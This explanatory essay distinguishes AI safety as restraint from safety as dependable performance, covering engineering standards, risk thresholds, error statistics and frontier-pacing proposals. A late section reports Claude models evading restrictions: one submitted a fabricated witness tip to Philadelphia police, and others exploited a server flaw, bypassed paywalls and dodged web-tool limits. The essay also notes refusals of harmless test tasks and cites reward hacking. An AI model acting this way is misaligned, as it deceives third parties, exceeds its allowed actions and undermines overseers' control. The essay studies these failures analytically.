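# Two Meanings of "AI Safety": Restraint on Deployment and Reliability in Operations

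## What people mean when they call an AI system safe

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers, companies, armed forces and governments often mean different things by the phrase. Most of the confusion is between two meanings, restraint in deploying a system and the system's reliability in operation.

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model to condense forty pages of field notes and intercepts into a one-page summary. Two people at the agency call the model safe. One means that the contract with the company that made it forbids anyone to use it for targeting, which is choosing whom or what to attack. The other means that its summaries were right 999 times in 1,000 in a test.

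Someone who calls an AI system safe because of a contract means safety as restraint, where a developer or government limits what people may build, release or do with the system. Someone who calls it safe because of a test means safety as dependable performance, where the system does its task in its real setting without unacceptable risk of harm. A system can be safe in one sense but not the other. For example, a model under a strict targeting ban can still drop the word "not" from a sentence about whether a building is a hospital, and a model that summarises accurately is, if anything, more tempting to a targeting team than one that summarises poorly.

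Strictly, the test result measures only reliability, the probability that a system does what it is specified to do for a given time and under given conditions. At that rate, an office that summarises 2,000 reports a day should expect about two bad summaries a day. That might not matter if the errors are wrong meeting dates, but it could be far too many if they are wrong positions for a refugee convoy. The figure supports a claim about safety only once somebody has worked out what the errors can lead to and how much of that is acceptable, a limit engineers call a risk threshold.

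### How the phrase came to carry both meanings

Engineers had a working idea of safety long before anyone applied the word to AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces it to the nuclear programmes of the Cold War and to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr asked how much risk a society would accept in exchange for a technology's benefits. He also thought that in a democracy technologists should only supply the numbers and leave others to decide what risk to accept. In this tradition, a reactor is safe when society tolerates the risk that remains.

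Computer scientists came to the subject later and with different concerns. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville claims to have coined "AI Safety" in 2010, as shorthand for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", though "Safe AI" appears in the title of a 1995 journal article. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists "Machine Ethics" and "Friendly AI" as more common names before then. Despite the word "engineering", Yampolskiy and Spellchecker worried mainly about a future machine far more capable than people. A single failure of such a machine might leave no chance of recovery, so they set a goal of zero failures, which they thought unattainable. They also ruled out finding faults the usual way, by running the software and seeing what happens. Their standard is much stricter than Starr's tolerable risk. If no failure is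 acceptable and no trial run is possible, it is easy to conclude that people should hold back from building such a machine.

The paper that gave the field its early technical agenda went the other way. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real systems. (Dario Amodei, the first author, was then at Google Brain and later co-founded Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.) They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

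- It knocks over a vase because that is the faster route (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it can find no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone, although it can only occasionally ask a human (scalable oversight).
- It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It brings habits from a factory floor into an office, where they do damage (distributional shift).

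Each of these is a failure of dependable performance, but not all are failures of reliability in the narrow sense. The robot that blinds itself may be perfectly satisfying a formal objective that its designer got wrong.

Amodei and colleagues thought that discussions of superintelligence tended to be speculative and imprecise, and they kept to the machine learning of the time. They also listed "abuse", the use of AI to attack or harm people, among the related problems they left to others, so a ban on using AI for targeting would have fallen outside their subject.

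The catastrophic meaning remained in use alongside theirs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), find that it is as old as the phrase itself and still common. The two meanings sometimes appear in adjacent sentences. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the field as concerned with long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), then lists the five cleaning-robot problems as what the field covers.

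The phrase "AI safety" entered high-level politics in 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That November, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper for Parliament, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The government's introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), says that AI safety has no universally agreed definition and offers a broad one, the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. The summit's agenda was narrower. It covered misuse, such as a bad actor getting help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Bias, misinformation and mass automation were left to other forums.

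The harm that Amodei and colleagues had set aside in 2016 was now at the top of the list. Better performance does not solve misuse, because a more capable model is also more useful to an attacker. The obvious remedies are limits on who gets the model and on what it will do for them. In Britain at least, the political meaning of "AI safety" leaned toward restraint from the beginning.

### From training to deployment, and who can set limits

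In training, the developer gathers and filters data, trains the model on it, and then adjusts the model's behaviour with examples and feedback. The developer controls nearly all of this stage. It can remove dangerous material from the data and train the model to refuse certain requests. A customer has little say unless it commissioned the work. Governments can regulate this stage by law. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks during development, as well as when the models are on the market and in use.

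Release means making the model available to people outside the organisation that built it. The developer decides whether to release it, to whom and in what form. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can watch for abuse, add filters and cut people off. If it publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, it gives up most of that control. Nobody can recall open weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. Governments can also impose duties at this stage, as California does by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and comply with them.

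Deployment means putting a system to work on real tasks. The system is usually a model connected to a database, an interface and perhaps some filters. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around several models. The customer has most of the control at this stage. The agency decides which reports go in, who checks the summaries against the originals and whether a targeting team may read them. The developer's use restriction, the rule against targeting, still binds the agency by contract. Refusals may do little to enforce it, though, because the model may receive only a request to summarise, with no indication of what the summary is for. Governments regulate deployers as well. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and give oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it.

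In the example, the agency buying the system has to accept the maker's terms, but the government it belongs to can change the laws the maker operates under. The government's dual role as customer and lawmaker is part of the background to the 2026 dispute over use restrictions between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

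Developers also deploy models inside their own companies, and outsiders learn little about this use, so a company may rely every day on a model it withholds from the public. Systems also change after deployment, as developers update them and customers attach new sources. The score of 999 in 1,000 was measured on one version and one set of reports. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict what happens in use.

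### Safety, security and alignment

Security is protection against attackers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates how it differs from safety with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob computes it again to see whether it matches. The checksum catches accidental errors, but it doesn't stop Eve, who can rewrite the message and attach a fresh checksum. To guard against her, Alice needs a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. In these terms, the summariser has a safety problem if it drops a "not" by accident, and a security problem if an enemy plants a report with hidden instructions that make it leave out a convoy.

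*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as protecting the system from hostile surroundings. Lin and colleagues instead define safety by unintended harm and security by deliberate attacks on the system. The two approaches usually agree, but they differ on the use the contract forbids, in which the agency's own staff pick targets from accurate summaries. Khlaaf's definition makes this a matter of safety, because the system is used to harm people outside it. It fits neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions well, because the harm is intended and the system has neither malfunctioned nor been attacked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a separate category, misuse, for harm that people cause deliberately, but a developer and an army may disagree about whether a lawful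 strike is misuse.

In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to national security and crime. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that some people use "AI security" to mean the protection of AI systems from cyber attack, while others use it to mean the consequences of advanced AI for national security. In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes that computer scientists use *anquan* only for safety and *anbao* for security.

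Some researchers equate safety with alignment, the match between a system's aims and the aims people intended it to have. Khlaaf argues that this confuses what a system is for with what it must not do along the way. Khlaaf's example is an automated car that is required to take the correct lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to speed up, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The car could take the correct lane every time and still cause crashes.

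The argument is strongest where the intention is itself harmful, because a system aligned with that intention will carry out the harm. One could reply that alignment should mean alignment with society's values, as some people already use the word. Khlaaf answers that well-meant specifications also produce unforeseen harm, so the separate risk assessment is still necessary. This seems right, and it also applies to the components around the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) locates some unsafe behaviour in tools, memory and retrieval, even where the underlying model is well aligned. For example, if a search tool fetches last year's report on a convoy, a perfectly aligned summariser will summarise it accurately but give an outdated location.

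### A system, an organisation's conduct and a field of research

"Safe" and "safety" also attach to different kinds of thing, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A system is safe or unsafe in a particular setting, as in the claim about 999 summaries in 1,000. The setting includes people. Singhal, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a property of the whole system, not of any single component. On that view, the analyst who is too busy to open the originals would be part of what makes the summariser safe or unsafe.

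An organisation's conduct can be safe in roughly the way a driver can be. The ban on targeting is an example of this kind of safety, as are frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers name levels of capability and promise safeguards for any model that reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Careful conduct makes a safe system more likely but doesn't prove that the system is safe. Singhal objects that the developer both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. Meta, for instance, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. Singhal grants that measures such as keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower real risk.

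AI safety is also a field of research, and researchers draw its boundaries for their own purposes. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, limit their agenda to technical work on general-purpose AI, which leaves out self-driving cars. This does not imply that self-driving cars are safe, but such boundaries influence who gets funding and whom governments consult. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) objects on similar grounds to reserving "safety" for the risk of human extinction, because doing so implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

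People easily confuse one meaning of "safe" with another. A company says, truthfully, that it does a lot of safety research, and a customer takes this to mean that the product is dependable. Or a company refuses to supply a model for some military purpose, and people conclude that the model must be faulty, when the refusal may have had nothing to do with its error rate. JD Vance, the US vice-president, confused two of these meanings in early 2025 when he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for building instead, starting with "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. Vance was presumably objecting to a reluctance to build, and someone can share that objection while wanting every plant to meet a strict risk threshold, but his wording doesn't allow for holding both views.

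## Safety as dependable performance in use

In safety engineering, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites versions of this definition going back to 1976 and describes it as a dominant one in industry, though not the only one. The paper also points out that how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, which differs between industries.

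Safety has traditionally concerned damage to human health, property and the environment. Ugly sentences make a summariser a worse product without making it dangerous. The danger also depends on where the system is used. If a newspaper ran the intelligence agency's summariser on its own archive, with the same error rate, the worst likely result would be a published correction.

### From a list of hazards to a safety argument

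Engineers apply the definition through standards such as IEC 61508 and MIL-STD-882. IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic and software-based safety equipment, such as the controls that shut down a boiler, and the car industry has its own version, ISO 26262. MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard for system safety. Khlaaf and Myers West quote its aim as "eliminating hazards, where possible, and minimizing risks where those hazards cannot be eliminated". Engineers follow much the same steps under either standard, which can be illustrated using the summariser and invented numbers.

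The engineers begin by listing hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm. For example, a summary might give the wrong position for a convoy, drop the "not" from a sentence about a hospital, or use last year's report.

They then estimate the risk of each hazard. The agency expects about two bad summaries a day, or 730 a year. Suppose one in a hundred of those misplaces people the army must not hit, and commanders act on one in ten of the misplaced positions before anyone notices. That makes about 0.7 wrongful strikes a year, or seven over a ten-year service life. MIL-STD-882 classes any hazard that could kill someone as "catastrophic", the highest of its four severity categories. An event that will happen several times in a system's life counts as "probable", the second-highest level of likelihood. In the standard's table, a catastrophic hazard with a probable likelihood is a "high"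 risk, the worst of the four main risk levels.

The risk level determines who may accept the risk. A programme manager can sign for a low risk, but a high one has to go to a much more senior official. If nobody will sign, the engineers have to reduce the risk, and MIL-STD-882 ranks the ways of doing so. The best is to remove the hazard by design, for instance by having ordinary software copy coordinates from the original report so that the model never writes them. Failing that, a separate program can compare the coordinates in the summary with those in the source and block any mismatch. Warnings rank below that, and training and written procedures come last, since a tired analyst may well skip an instruction to check the originals.

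IEC 61508 adds a way to calculate how dependable a protective device must be. Suppose a boiler would reach a dangerous pressure once every ten years, and the owner and the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The automatic cut-off may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act. The standard groups such targets into four "safety integrity levels", and this one falls in level 3, which covers failure rates between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times. Software does not wear out as a valve does, and its faults are usually there from the start. For software, the standard also prescribes methods of specifying, writing and testing the program at each level.

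The engineers also have to convince someone else that the system is safe. In many industries they write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, and an assessor checks it for weaknesses. (Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of borrowing such terms and stripping them of their meaning.) One weakness in the summariser's safety case might be that the test was too small. If the agency tried 1,000 reports and found one error, the true error rate could plausibly be almost five in 1,000, which would mean nine or ten bad summaries a day instead of two. To show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than one in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 reports in a row without a mistake.

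The work continues once the system is in use. Operators record incidents and near misses, and each surprise goes on the list of hazards. Whenever the model or the reports change, someone has to redo the estimates.

### How safe is safe enough

All this presupposes a threshold, and the nuclear industry found it hard to agree on one. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed an upper bound on a plant's risk of about 100 deaths a year per million people (10⁻⁴ per person per year), roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He also proposed a much lower target for designers, who could only estimate a plant's risk by calculation. The gap between the two allowed for errors in their calculations.

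The published figures for the lower target are inconsistent. Khlaaf and Myers West give it as 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year and also as 0.1 deaths a year per million people. But 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million, and 0.1 per million would be 10⁻⁷. The abstract of Starr's own article has the same mismatch, so they copied the figures correctly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) repeated it in a 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

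Starr probably meant 10⁻⁸. He described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, and a common estimate of that risk is one death a year per million people. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, also read the target as 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 times lower than the upper bound. They worried that such a wide gap might cancel the benefit of having a number at all.

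In a study for the RAND Corporation, Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed criteria and found little consensus. The proposed criteria for core melt frequency alone ranged from one in two million years of reactor operation to about one in 220. Criteria that differed by orders of magnitude often had equally plausible justifications.

In 1983 the NRC adopted a relative measure for a trial period. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Accidents then killed a little under 500 Americans per million each year, so the limit came to about 0.5 per million, between Starr's two figures. The NRC left sabotage out because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. AI has the same problem, because an engineer can estimate how often a summariser errs by accident but has no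 comparable rate for errors that an enemy causes on purpose.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, no government or international body has settled a general threshold for AI. They reject average human performance, which some people propose, as the threshold for safety-critical uses because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably. A human analyst tends to make mistakes on difficult reports, where colleagues know to look, while a model may get an easy one wrong. This is a good objection to comparing error rates, but a weaker one to comparing the total expected harm with and without the system, since an agency that rejects the summariser still has to rely on somebody's reading of the reports.

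### Where reliability and safety come apart

Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. One of her examples of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical reactor controlled by a computer. The programmers had instructions that, if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the flow of water stayed low, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. The computer had followed its specification, but the people who wrote the specification had not thought about a gearbox fault at that moment in the process.

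The opposite case is a railway signal that often breaks down but always turns red when it does. Trains run late, but they don't collide. This works only because a stopped train is safe. An aircraft can't safely stop in mid-air, so an unreliable aircraft engine is also dangerous.

A summariser that declined to summarise any report mentioning civilians, and passed the original to an analyst, would fail safely, like the railway signal, as long as the analysts had time to read. During an evacuation, the delay could kill people. A lower error rate also does not make the summariser safer if the developer fixed only dates and spellings.

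### What small error rates add up to

Even where reliability is the right thing to measure, a high percentage can mislead. Suppose the agency wants to find the one vehicle in 1,000 that carries weapons. Its detector flags 95% of armed vehicles (its sensitivity) and passes over 95% of unarmed ones (its specificity). Among 100,000 vehicles, 100 are armed, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 unarmed vehicles, or 5%. Of its 5,090 alarms, only 95, about 2%, are correct.

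At a checkpoint where one vehicle in ten is armed, the same detector would be right in about 68% of its alarms. Whether 2% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. It may be acceptable if a soldier then checks the vehicle, but it would be unacceptable if the alarm triggered a missile.

Errors also accumulate in agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and a task takes 100 steps that must all go right, it finishes the task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 99% of the time, it would need to get 99.99% of its steps right. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes one. If the agent with 99% reliability per step fixed half its errors, it would finish about 61% of the time.

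*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), shows that current models do not make errors independently. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers arranged 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each. The five averaged 85.8% on that measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

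One of the five, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, got 96.8% of single tries right. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 of 16 tries right only 59% of the time, but it did so 85.8% of the time because many of its errors were on the same few questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions a model got wrong on every try, and half to questions it got right on only some tries.

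Testers can find repeatable errors, but a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its close variants. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused very few failures. An agency that tested its summariser on a hundred reports about convoys might therefore still learn little about how it would handle the next one.

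Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their percentages are not error rates for ordinary work. People are not perfectly consistent either. Individual testers using only pen and paper got about 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did.

Misread images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. On this evidence, an agency has more reason to worry about using a model to count vehicles in photographs than to sort a list.

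Kelly and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, reasoning that a model should not refuse harmless tasks such as counting coffee mugs. Such refusals make a model unreliable but don't hurt anyone. Only Anthropic's models refused any tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### A false tip to the police

The exam consists of single questions, and the models had no tools. An agent with web access can do harm directly. In July 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

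Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past their web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

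Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

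The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police website's filter had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The model completed the task quite competently. It found a form, worked out what it was for and wrote a plausible entry. As with Leveson's chemical reactor, the people who wrote the instructions had left out a hazard. Better task performance could have made things worse, since a more convincing tip might have got past the spam filter.

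When a model invents a witness statement, its judgement is arguably at fault, since no sensible person needs to be told not to do that. Anthropic seems to blame both the model's judgement and the instructions. A Korean developers' forum summarises its explanation in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Most of the disclosed cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that cannot finish its task as instructed works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures. But users give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on alignment training and on classifiers, which are programs that check for bad behaviour.

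Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. That is a fair description of what happened, but a risk assessment also has to cover what could have happened, and the safeguard that worked here was someone else's spam filter. Anthropic's own monitoring did not lead to a report for more than eleven weeks. The company has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a restraint that will stay in place until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

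### Models with no fixed task

Safety engineers start from a description of what a system is for, which is hard to give for a general-purpose model. Haiku 4.5 was an extreme case because it was making up its own tasks. A boiler cut-off has one job, but people use the same general-purpose model to translate letters, write software and ask about a rash, and nobody can list the hazards of all those uses in advance. Even an error rate is an average over some mix of tasks, and every customer has a different mix. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation where Khlaaf and Myers West work, concludes that nobody can usefully evaluate AI for military or safety-critical work "in the abstract". An assessment has to address a specific use in a specific setting.

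One reply is to assess the system that a customer builds with the model, rather than the model itself. The agency knows that it wants summaries of field reports, and it knows who will read them and what those readers might do next, so it can complete the whole procedure. This approach is sound, but it takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the use changes. Staff with access to a capable model will also find uses for it that nobody assessed.

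The car industry has a way to divide the work between suppliers and carmakers. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a part without knowing which car it will go into, provided that it states its assumptions about the car and the carmaker then checks whether they hold. An AI developer could likewise state that its model is suitable for summaries only if a person checks every position against the source. But a brake supplier can say fairly precisely what its part will do when the assumptions hold, and the results of Kelly and colleagues make it doubtful that an AI developer could be as precise about how its model will handle the next report.

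A more promising reply is to limit what the model can do, whatever its task turns out to be. MIL-STD-882 takes a somewhat similar approach to software. Because engineers can rarely put a trustworthy probability on a software failure, they grade software by how much control it has over a hazard, and test it more rigorously the more control it has. Software that acts alone gets more scrutiny than software that informs a person who has time to check. An agent that could read web pages but not submit anything could not have sent the police a tip, whatever task it invented. But people often want agents because they can submit things. Limiting control also doesn't prevent every harm. The summariser controls nothing, and people could still die if a commander trusts a wrong summary.

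The AI Now Institute goes further and argues for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is enough evidence of safety. A moratorium on using AI to choose targets follows from the engineering approach, because the harm from failure is extreme and the evidence of safety is thin. But a moratorium on all military uses fits badly with the institute's own insistence on judging each use in its setting. The evidence needed to let an army draft canteen menus with a model, for example, is much easier to get.

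## Safety as restraint on building, release and use

Developers can hold back at three points. They can delay building a model or never build it, build it but keep it to themselves or a chosen few, or release it with limits on what people may do with it. Governments can order restraint at any of these points. Early restraint prevents more harm, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist, but it also gives up more of the model's benefits.

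### Holding back on building

Some dangers arise before a company releases anything. A thief can take the weights of an unreleased model, and a model working inside the company can do damage there. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that a company with poor security can lose its research methods to people who will use them to do harm, even if it never builds a dangerous model itself. Westover belongs to the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group that favours slowing AI down. He compares a plan to stop only at deployment to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected.

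The best-known call for restraint in building is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company in July 2023. No leading lab carried out the pause.

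In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a November statement calling the company unsafe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors went ahead. That may be right, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

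By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which make the most capable models, had asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Amodei and Kaplan signed it (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

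### Six weeks and fourteen days

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, he disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities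 to safety.

The AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small, presumably because research continues during the delay. A training run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic's researchers have learned since November.

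That figure measures how long the danger is delayed, which is only part of what Anthropic wanted. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if the whole field is delayed by only two days. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it has done so.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, which then help build theirs. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and wants legislation to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

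Lifland reports that the 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays can exceed the wait because each new model brings another wait. They are still short because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

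Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of results don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from very wide distributions. The results still suggest that Amodei's measures would fall short of the stated goal. In September he had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year.

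Other critics think slowing down is the wrong aim. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls comparing the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. Slowing down still gives more time, which is useful if somebody spends it finding out where the danger lies. The dispute is largely about how long that would take.

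### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limits on how capable models may become, with perplexity as one way of measuring them. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it spreads its probability over all the tokens that might come next. To measure perplexity, testers take text the model has not seen and look up the probability q it gave to each token that really came next. They then average the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

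log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) / N

Researchers also call this average the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own log-perplexity figures. He puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

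In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted lines to OpenAI's data. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued, a company would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

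Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Perplexity appeals partly because the same limit would work whether people or AI models had found the improvements.

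In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This general argument for restraint applies even to a system with no faults. But Altman and Brockman also expect the limits to loosen as safeguards improve, and Downes (2026), in a commentary on the piece, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that moves only after a company has proved its safeguards would still hold back a company that could not. Much depends on who judges the proof, which Pachocki does not specify.

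In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining and takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and get rewards for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites an example from the published figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

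Kaplan also argues that perplexity is easy to game and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That is worrying because reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, such as reward hacking, which the cleaning robot did when it switched off its vision.

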